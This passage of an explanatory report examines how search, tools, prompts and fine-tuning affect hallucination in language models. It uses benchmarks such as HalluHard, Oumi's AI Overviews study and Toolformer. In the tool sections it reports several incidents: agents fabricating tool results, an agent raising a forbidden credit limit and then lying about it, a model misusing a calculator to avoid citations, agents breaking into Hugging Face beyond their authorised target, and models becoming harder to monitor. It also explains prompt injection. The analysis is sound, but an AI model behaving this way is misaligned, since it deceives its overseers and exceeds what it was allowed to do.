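Research and medicine account for more than 90% of Claude's improvement. Search made no clear difference to Claude's programming answers or GPT-5.2-thinking's legal answers. Both error rates rose, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. However, GPT-5.2-thinking's programming errors fell by half.

Search helped least overall in law, where about a third of each model's cited claims failed the check even with search. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, though its rate was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Claude's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

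The paper does not explain why search helped so little in law. Models may already know the names and citations of prominent cases, and most of their remaining errors may concern page references and the details of rulings. To correct those errors, a model would have to read a long judgment, not just find it.

Only these two models ran both with and without search. The judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned for Gemini, and the interfaces the researchers used for the open-weight models had no built-in search. Both companies have since released newer models. The results also reflect each company's default search settings. A system built for one field, with its own collection of judgments or guidelines, might do better.

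In law, research and medicine, models also generally made errors more often in later answers than in the first. A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from, much as a bad retrieved passage does. In the research conversations, models without search repeated some of the wrong references from their first answer. The share repeated ranged from just under 4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn because the conversations tended to move from building a whole program to fixing one function.

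### Real citations that do not support the claim

For the research questions, *HalluHard* separates reference errors from content errors. The last column of the table is calculated by subtracting the reference errors from all failed claims, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
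| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

The two kinds of error overlap, because a paper that does not exist cannot support a claim. With search, both models cited far fewer papers that were invented or wrongly described. But the number of claims that GPT-5.2-thinking attached to real papers that did not support them stayed about the same. Because it cited more real papers with search, the share of those citations that did not support the claim still fell, from about 66% to 49%. Claude's share fell further, from about 74% to 24%.

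Search results supply titles and links, so a model that copies them doesn't need to invent a reference. Paper titles appear in many places online, but the details of a method or result, which a model may need to support a claim, often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found, so a model can cite the right paper and still have to guess what it says.

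Their choice of sources may explain much of the gap between the two models. *HalluHard* notes that Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. An encyclopedia article is an ordinary web page that a model can open and read. Claude's lower error rate therefore doesn't prove that it reads sources more carefully, and its citations may be less useful to someone who wants the original research.

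Search also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. By the figures above, a reader who checks only that each cited paper exists and matches its description would catch about 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed claims when it answers without search, but only 12% when it uses search. For Claude, the share drops from 46% to 24%. To find the rest, the reader has to open the papers and compare them with the claims.

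### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews reach far more people than any research test does. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi tested them on the short factual questions from SimpleQA. According to Futurism's *Good Enough*, each of two rounds involved 4,326 searches. The first round was in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and the second was in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

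Oumi's software entered each question into Google, opened the overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It then followed the overview's links, most of which lead to a particular fragment of a web page. Oumi kept only the overviews whose links all led to fragments it could locate. One language model judged whether the overview answered the question correctly. Another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, judged whether the fragments supported each claim.

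The results in the first two rows below are from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The third row is calculated from them.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully backed by their links | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully backed, as a share of all overviews | 54% | 40% |

Oumi itself gives 39% for the last cell. The newer model was right more often, but the pages it linked to fully supported far fewer of its overviews.

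Oumi suggests that the change may be a side effect of reasoning, because others have found that reasoning models hallucinate more. In *HalluHard*, however, reasoning reduced errors in OpenAI's models and made little difference in DeepSeek's. Gemini 3 may also have learned more facts in training and rely less on its sources, in which case it could give the right answer beside links that do not contain it. The results do not show which explanation is right, because Google does not disclose all the text the model is given before it writes an overview.

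That gap in knowledge also affects the measurement, because Oumi assumed that the model had seen each page's title and address and the linked fragment. If another paragraph on the same page supported a claim, the check could still mark it as unsupported. The *New York Times*, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, describes such overviews as linking to websites that did not completely support them. This is a stronger claim than a comparison with fragments can justify.

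An overview can also be correct without being fully backed, because correctness depends only on whether it answers the question, while full backing requires support for every claim, including background that nobody asked for. For example, an overview that gives the right birthday and adds an unsupported remark about the person's school counts as correct but not fully backed. Oumi did not check whether such additional remarks were true.

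Using one AI model to check another introduces errors. Oumi defends the practice as standard and says it checked samples by hand to estimate how often its judges were wrong. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, it found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That sample is small for estimating rates across thousands of overviews. Oumi also ran the test with its own tool, HallOumi++, which it had not released to the public, so outsiders could not repeat the check with the same tool. The tool's labels include "inferred" and "common knowledge" as well as "lie", but Oumi does not explain in its account which of them it counted as unsupported.

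Google called the study flawed. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets. This is a reasonable response to the complaint about incorrect answers, but it does not address the complaint about what people search for, because both sets contain the same kind of question. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so AI Overviews probably make fewer errors on ordinary searches.

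This matters for the study's most widely repeated figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year are about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that the average search is as difficult as a SimpleQA question. Neither assumption is likely to be true, and Oumi's software had to repeat some searches because the first assumption failed and no overview appeared.

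The individual errors show that Google often found the right source and still gave a wrong answer. For a question about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the website that lists him as a member, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. For a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The sources were at fault in a question about when the Bob Marley Museum opened. The overview gave 1987 instead of 1986, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Facebook was the second most common source among the 5,380 that Google cited, and Reddit was fourth. Facebook appeared somewhat more often with incorrect answers (7%) than with correct ones (5%).

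Oumi's study measured how many errors remained after grounding, but not how many grounding removed, because Oumi did not ask the same models the same questions without search. The Decoder points out that the study also did not test whether people would have found better answers by reading ordinary search results.

### Answers from a supplied document

When a user supplies the document, the model doesn't need to search, so any unsupported claim comes from how it reads and writes. Google's FACTS benchmark includes such a test, called Grounding. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Joren and colleagues similarly found that models make errors even when the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question.

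Hacks/Hackers advises some scepticism because Google created the benchmark and a Google model came first overall. However, OpenAI's model was slightly ahead on Grounding, so that part shows no sign of favouring Google. Google also keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. A greater limitation is that the tasks are artificial and leave out problems a journalist faces when working from many conflicting documents before a deadline.

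Tests that use supplied documents can also become too easy. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they add unsupported statements when summarising articles, found that the leading models had bunched at the top of its original ranking, so it replaced the articles with a larger, harder set. A model's hallucination rate may therefore rise between the old ranking and the new one even though the model has not changed. The ranking counts only the articles that a model did summarise, and a separate column shows the share summarised. Without that column, a model could improve its position unnoticed by declining the difficult articles.

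### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference between published rates comes from the choice of questions. SimpleQA uses deliberately difficult questions, and *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by collecting questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its main set focuses on questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer correctly. A low score on that set gives some indication of how a model handles poor search results, but not of how often it is wrong in everyday use.

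Models also hallucinate more about obscure subjects. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5 without reasoning or search made errors in 28.7% of its answers about Python and 62.0% of those about Elixir, a far less widely used programming language. Search can narrow such gaps. GPT-5.2-thinking with search made errors in 11.3% of its Python answers and 18.0% of its Elixir answers. When the researchers asked short questions about artworks and papers, models also gave more false answers about obscure real works than about invented ones, because they declined to answer about the invented ones more often.

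Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim. If the sources support each claim with a probability of 95%, and claims fail independently, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being fully supported, and one with twenty claims has a 36% chance. *HalluHard* reduces this effect by sampling at most five claims from each answer, but the error rate per claim can then stay stable while the number of errors grows. In law, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,073 at its highest. Its error rate hardly changed, but the number of failed claims in the sample rose from about 550 to about 650.

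The unit counted can make the same answers look good or bad. For the overviews written by Gemini 3, Oumi's results give at least four error rates:

- 9% of the overviews answered the question wrongly.
- 33% of the claims lacked support in the cited sources.
- 56% of the correct overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.
- 61% of all overviews were either wrong or not fully supported.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5 on a knowledge test without search. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it hallucinated on about 37% of all questions.

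Finally, published error rates may be measured with or without search, and this can change which model looks better. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average error rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search (53.8% against 60.0%), but a higher one with search (38.2% against 30.2%). An assistant that can search may also answer some questions from memory. If Claude searched for a random half of the questions in this test, its average error rate would be about 45%, not the 30% that a user would expect if they assumed it always searched.

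## What do plugins and other tools correct, and what new errors do they bring?

A tool corrects errors only in the step it performs. A calculator will multiply two numbers correctly, but the model still decides whether to use it, chooses the numbers and reports the answer. The model can go wrong at any of these points, and it can invent a result or describe a calculation that never took place. If the tool sends emails or places orders, a mistake can have consequences before anyone reads the answer.

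### A multiplication sent to a calculator

Suppose a hotel manager asks an assistant what 347 towels will cost at £8.60 each, plus 20% tax. The application has already added a description of each available tool to the model's input. For the calculator, this gives its name, its purpose and the format of a request. The model generates tokens as usual, but it writes a request before it answers:

calculator(347 × 8.60 × 1.20)

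The application's software recognises the format, stops the model and passes the expression to the calculator, which is an ordinary program. The calculator returns 3581.04. The software adds this to the model's input, and the model continues, "The towels will cost £3,581.04." If the task needs another tool, the model writes another request and the steps repeat.

With the calculator, the model doesn't have to predict the digits of the total, where a slightly wrong number can look as plausible as the right one. It only has to copy the result, though the three errors in the table remain possible.

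| Error | Request | Calculator returns | Total in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 347 × 8.60 × 1.20 | 3581.04 | £3,581.04 |
| Wrong formula: tax left out | 347 × 8.60 | 2984.20 | £2,984.20 |
| Wrong argument: 374 for 347 | 374 × 8.60 × 1.20 | 3859.68 | £3,859.68 |
| Result misreported | 347 × 8.60 × 1.20 | 3581.04 | £3,518.04 |

The calculator worked correctly every time, so a better calculator would not help.

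### From ChatGPT plugins to a common protocol

OpenAI introduced plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, named twelve outside companies that had built the first ones, including the travel agency Expedia and the computation service Wolfram. OpenAI also added its own web browser and code interpreter. Each outside developer supplied a short file with one description of the plugin for people and another for the model. When a user switched a plugin on, its documentation went into the model's input.

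OpenAI has since retired plugins. When it announced them, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting models to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), now serves as such a standard. Its shared format lets a developer build a tool once and connect it to many AI applications.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its main change is a "stateless" core, so a tool's server no longer has to store session data between requests. The MCP project's release list also includes stricter authorisation. An official extension lets a tool supply an interactive page, which the application displays in an isolated frame. Tools declare these pages in advance so that the application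 can check them (Model Context Protocol project, 2026).

Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure does not measure the number of users. The protocol standardises only how requests and results are sent, so a request can follow it and still contain the wrong formula.

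### How a model learns to call tools

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, produce its own training examples. They gave it a few demonstrations of each tool and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They then ran every call, kept only those whose results helped GPT-J predict the words that followed, and fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included.

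The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L is the model's prediction loss on the text after the call, which is lower when the model gives the actual words a higher probability. L⁺ is the loss when the model has read both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Including the second keeps a call from getting credit for hints in its own wording. The threshold τ is the required margin, which the researchers set separately for each tool.

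The loss itself is a weighted sum over the next tokens:

L = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₀ is the probability of the first token after the call, p₁ that of the second, and so on. The weights fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call counts as useful only if it comes just before the words it helps to predict.

Suppose the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test" contains a call that divides 400 by 1400 just before "29". If the result raises the model's probability for the token "29" from 5% to 60% and leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged, the loss falls by ⅓ × (log 0.60 − log 0.05), or about 0.83 with natural logarithms. That is enough to keep the call at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0.

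The rule rewards better prediction, which is not quite the same as usefulness. One web page contained the phrase "catch this fast train to success", and a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a hit single that still lowered the loss by 0.92. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Schick and colleagues then compared the trained model with its tools switched on and off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3, an OpenAI model about 25 times as large, had no tools.

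| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before training | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, tools off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer, tools on | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the math word problems it was tested on, yet it still got more than half of them wrong. The calculator could do the arithmetic, but the model had to work out from the wording which calculation to request. It could also call the calculator only once per problem, and its training data contained no examples of using one call's result as the input to the next.

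Current models can chain tool calls, and developers train them differently. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company trained these two models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning, and they can search the web or run Python code as they reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If running code tends to lead to correct answers, the model learns to run code without anyone marking individual calls as useful. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't discourage the model from giving a false account of how it reached that answer.

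### The same model with and without a tool

Tools help newer models unevenly, as *HalluHard* found for web search. In OpenAI's tests, browsing raised o3's score by 7% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work relevant to biological threats, but did not raise o4-mini's score.

The gains were small partly because the question writers chose facts that people know from having tried a procedure or contacted the researchers behind it. Search helps little when nobody has written the answer down. OpenAI had not published the questions either, so the models could not look up the test itself. But both models could search the same web and only o3 benefited, which suggests that the result also depends on how well a model searches and reads. OpenAI no longer offers either model. These figures are also weak evidence about calculation, where a tool can supply an exact answer every time.

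### Sending a draft back for revision

A developer can also have other software check each draft before the user sees it, instead of waiting for the model to request a tool. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Augmenter, an early system of this kind built at Microsoft. It retrieves evidence, has ChatGPT write a draft from it and scores the draft. If the score is too low, the system adds a message to the input and has ChatGPT write another draft, repeating this until one passes.

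In an example from Microsoft's (2024) summary of the research, a user asked about an Indian restaurant, and the first draft scored below the threshold. The software returned feedback that the response was inconsistent with the knowledge provided, and the second draft passed.

The score, called Knowledge F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

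| Task | ChatGPT alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News conversations | 26.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| Customer service | 31.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |

Feedback added 1.5 points in news conversations and 3.3 in customer service. Better evidence made a much larger difference. With the passages that people had used to write the reference answers, scores reached 57.4 in news and 45.6 in customer service, even without feedback. In customer service, a fixed message asking for another attempt scored 37.4, about the same as the 37.1 for a specific critique written by ChatGPT.

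Peng and colleagues conclude that the system significantly reduces hallucinations, but word overlap is weak evidence for this. "The restaurant has parking" shares almost every word with "The restaurant has no parking" but means the opposite. As with AGREE, the answers were selected and graded with the same measure, which may exaggerate the gain.

People who rated 948 customer-service examples preferred the system's answers, scoring them 45.1 for usefulness against 34.1 for ChatGPT alone. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on usefulness was 0.15, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The extra drafts also make users wait longer, because the system often runs the model twice for one answer.

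### Missing, needless and mistaken calls

A tool can't help if the model doesn't call it. When Toolformer always wrote the most likely next token, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, and answered 19.3% of all the questions correctly. When Schick and colleagues had the software start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely, the model called a tool for every question and answered 26.3% correctly.

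Calling a tool every time also has drawbacks, because each call takes time and a search can return a misleading passage. Toolformer was somewhat selective about when it used tools. On a test of completing factual statements, it used no tool for about 60% of them when it could make a call only if that was its most likely next token. It got 44.3% of those right, compared with 34.9% across the whole set when it had no tools. This selectivity disappeared when the software forced more calls.

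A model may also call a tool for the wrong purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive. A record of a tool call therefore does not prove that the model used the tool to find the answer.

Tool calls can also rest on false assumptions. For example, a coding agent, which is a model that edits and runs software over many steps, may try to open a file that does not exist. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of them. The share was 46.6% in runs that failed and 32.3% in runs that solved the problem. Among affected runs, failed runs averaged 5.3 hallucinated calls and successful runs averaged 3.1.

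Differences in problem difficulty do not fully explain the gap, because it also appeared among problems that some runs solved and others did not. But failed runs may last longer and so contain more calls of every kind. The successful runs also show that a run can succeed despite a mistaken call. If the software returns an error, the agent can look for the right file.

### Invented results

Tools often fail without returning an error message that would alert the model to the problem. For example, a stock database might report that a lookup succeeded but return only the first two digits of the quantity.

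*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) used 1,024 tasks in which the model had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either gave a value that the result could not support or declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy. This never happened when the tool's status was "error". When the status was "ok" but the returned value was empty, outdated, cut off or otherwise unusable, the rate reached 45.3%.

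Every tool in this experiment failed, so the figures do not measure how often invented results occur in ordinary use. They suggest a simple remedy, though. A developer can have the software check each result and report an error if it is incomplete, and can tell the model in advance what counts as a failure. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for a failed tool. With the standard prompt of one of them, CrewAI, 24.7% of responses were dishonest.

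In other cases the tool never runs, and the model fabricates its use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs by 13 models that ended in semantically wrong answers. In these runs, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%.

Much of this came from the software around the models. In the hotel example, the software stops the model after it writes a request, but in this study a model could go straight on to a final answer that included the result it expected from the tool. The software accepted that answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Of 469 wrong runs in which commercial models made no tool call, 462 followed this pattern.

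Another comparison in the same study supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's built-in call format. These are older models, and according to the paper, the rates describe their behavior in this particular setup. Before retraining or replacing the model, a company whose assistant invents results should therefore check whether its own software waits for the tool.

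Agents can still make false reports even with better software. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that, during cybersecurity tasks, often made up what a tool had done or claimed progress without evidence. For example, it said, "Okay, now we have the source code!" The problem was worst in failed attempts, where a confident summary is most likely to mislead someone who reads only the end.

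A model can also use a tool and lie about it. In a test described in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, gave an agent an urgent task and a budget of 100 computing credits, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about this, it said it had kept to the original limit. Apollo's prompts strongly pushed the model towards its goal, so the test shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Developers can check for both lies and honest mistakes by comparing the model's account with the software's own log of tool calls.

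### Retrieved text that reads like an instruction

A language model receives the text a tool returns in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request and the developer's instructions. If a web page or email contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the text. It is hard to eliminate because grounding also depends on models following what is in their input.

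When OpenAI launched plugins, it warned that its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails or misuse information they received. The company limited its first browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms. This restriction limits what a model can do if it is misled, but does not prevent that from happening.

AI developers also train models to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini on examples of conflicting messages, in which its own system messages took precedence over a developer's messages, and a developer's over a user's. Text from a web page should have less authority than any of these, but a model can apply this ranking only if it tracks where each sentence came from.

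OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports separate tests for prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user may be the victim. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not establish that it resists prompt injection, because a model could resist jailbreaks well and still follow a command in a document the user asked it to summarise.

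### When a false statement becomes an action

Without tools, an assistant can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. Granados presents this as a waste of the person's time, but it also gives them a chance to notice a mistake. If the assistant tells a hotel manager to order 374 towels, the manager may remember asking for 347. An assistant with access to the supplier's ordering system could place the order before the manager sees the number.

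A developer can restore this check by requiring approval before a purchase, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company. Other limits don't require human approval. For example, OpenAI ran its 2023 code interpreter in an isolated environment with no internet access, which prevented faulty code from affecting outside systems but also made the tool less useful.

Such limits matter more as agents become more capable, because an agent that cannot complete a task by permitted means may try others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without the released product's safeguards, and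 GPT-6 Astra in none.

This is the developer's own result on one test, which it designed after a known failure, so the zero may not hold in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports that the model's "monitorability" has decreased, meaning misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning and actions. The company now monitors all of the model's tool use for outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it says requires significant computing power.

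## What can prompts and example sets written for one application change?

A developer can also change a model's answers without adding documents or tools, by giving it instructions or examples. This works well for controlling when the model answers, how long its answers are and whether it keeps to its sources, but it does little to help the model detect errors in those sources.

### One pharmacy assistant, three methods

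Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants an assistant that answers customers' questions only from its medicine leaflets. Software already searches the leaflets and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. A customer asks whether she can take her tablets while breastfeeding, but the search returns a passage that covers only the dose. The assistant should tell her that the passage doesn't answer her question and refer her to a pharmacist. Without guidance, it may answer from what the model learned in training.

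The easiest remedy is a system prompt: "Answer only from the leaflet passages supplied. If they do not contain the answer, say so and refer the customer to a pharmacist." The model receives this before every message, which makes it more likely to refer the customer and less likely to guess.

The pharmacy can also put worked examples in the input. One might show a question about storage, a passage that gives the right temperature, and a good answer. Another might show a question that the passage does not cover, followed by a referral. The pharmacy can use examples to show what is awkward to write as a rule, such as how much of a leaflet to repeat.

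Instructions and worked examples affect a model's answers only while they are in its input. They don't change the model itself, so if an engineer deletes them, it answers as it did before they were added. The model must process them again for every message, which takes computing, but a pharmacy using the model can change its policy by editing a sentence.

The third method is supervised fine-tuning, which is also the usual first stage of RLHF. The pharmacy collects several hundred questions with their leaflet passages and has a pharmacist approve an answer to each. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction loss on these answers. This is the loss Toolformer's filter used, except that every answer token counts equally.

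If the next token in an approved answer is "pharmacist" and the model gives it a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.22 at 80%. After training, the model tends to refer customers to a pharmacist even when its input contains no instruction to do so. It may also do this when the pharmacy uses it for something else, and the only sure way to undo the change is to restore the old weights.

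Instructions can also define what counts as harmful in a particular application. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024) gives the example of a question about causing an explosion with certain products. An assistant for professional chemists might reasonably answer it, but a maths assistant for schoolchildren should not. The researchers therefore put a system message and one worked example before their test questions. This makes the expected behaviour clear, but a model can lose marks for giving a sensible answer in the wrong form.

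### Instructions to use only the sources or admit uncertainty

Current models very closely follow an instruction to use only the supplied sources, even when no sources are supplied. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions. The supplied facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact in three parts, such as "Australia, capital, Canberra". A strict prompt limited the models to these facts, while a permissive one also allowed them to use their own knowledge. Canedo scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer.

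| Facts in the input | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Facts for an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

When the input contained no facts, the strict prompt removed almost all the answers the models could have given from memory. The pharmacy would want this, because a missing leaflet should lead to a referral, but a general assistant would lose many correct answers.

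Canedo warns against concluding from the first row that the strict prompt lowers the score by about 0.05 when the sources are good. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, and the scoring software treated the two formats differently. Changing one scoring rule reversed which prompt scored higher.

Canedo also retracted an earlier result, in which supplying facts appeared to harm answers to questions that required linking three or four facts. That version of the experiment used the strict prompt when facts were supplied and the permissive prompt when they were not. With the strict prompt in both conditions, supplying facts helped on questions that required linking three facts, and the result for four was inconclusive. A pharmacy testing whether its leaflets help should likewise use the same instructions with and without them.

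Instructing a model to answer only from retrieved passages can make it less accurate than it is without retrieval. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, about six percentage points more than with the passages its search returned. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as the American footballer Colin Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but with retrieval it replied that there was not enough information. When the researchers supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. The comparison with the no-passage test is not exact, because that test had to use a different instruction.

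Following the supplied text is dangerous when that text is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a false one of the same type. For example, a passage about the singer of a song kept its biographical details but named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The models were explicitly instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they replied to at most 3% of questions. When the passages included a false answer, they replied to 41.6%. Of those replies, 63% repeated the false answer and 3% gave the correct one.

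The instruction is to check whether the passages contain an answer, and a false passage does contain one. Asking the models to reason about the passages first made little difference. Setiawan also had each model answer without passages, and abstain if it was confident and its answers with and without passages disagreed. This cut replies based on misleading passages to 13.3%, but threw away many correct answers. In the pharmacy, such a check could block the answer whenever a leaflet had changed since the model's training, which is when the leaflet is most useful. The three models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

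Telling a model to admit uncertainty also affects its answers when it has no documents. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, tried a system prompt that described when to say "I don't know". Models, including those that reason before answering, abstained more often and still answered most of the answerable questions. A developer can also state in the prompt how many points the model will lose for a wrong answer.

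Some tests of such instructions measure compliance more than accuracy. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with the space for the source left empty. It counted any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. A low hallucination rate on that test means the model declined as instructed, but does not show how many false answers the instruction prevented.

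### Instructions to be brief

An instruction unrelated to accuracy can still reduce it. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions taken largely from satirical articles. One question asked which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement.

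Some system prompts were neutral, such as an instruction to answer the user's questions, while others included an instruction to be brief or concise. Three language models judged whether each response repeated or accepted false information. Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting false information, by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There was no significant effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

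*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a post from Giskard, the company that developed Phare, suggests that a rebuttal takes more words than an answer. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy assistant how many antibiotic tablets to take for a cold. A one-line answer can repeat the dose on the leaflet, but a good answer must also explain that antibiotics do not treat colds. Developers often ask for short answers to save money and time, so the pharmacy could easily cause this problem by accident. It might instruct the assistant in the prompt to correct any mistake in the question first, and then test whether this helps.

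The study deliberately left out reasoning models. Giskard added them in December 2025, and Berenstein (2025) reported results for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better at noticing false assumptions in questions. The post does not repeat the comparison between brief and neutral instructions, so the size of the effect in these models is unknown. Giskard sells testing services for AI applications, which gives it a commercial interest in finding faults.

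The wording of a prompt can affect hallucination rates as much as the choice of model. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) measure how far a model's hallucination rate under each prompt lies from its average across all the prompts. For example, rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would give a mean distance of 6.7 percentage points. The median across their models was 7.9 points. When they kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, the equivalent figure was 5.7 points. Both figures depend heavily on the prompts and models they chose, which included models as old as Llama 2.

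### When a model breaks a condition it has read

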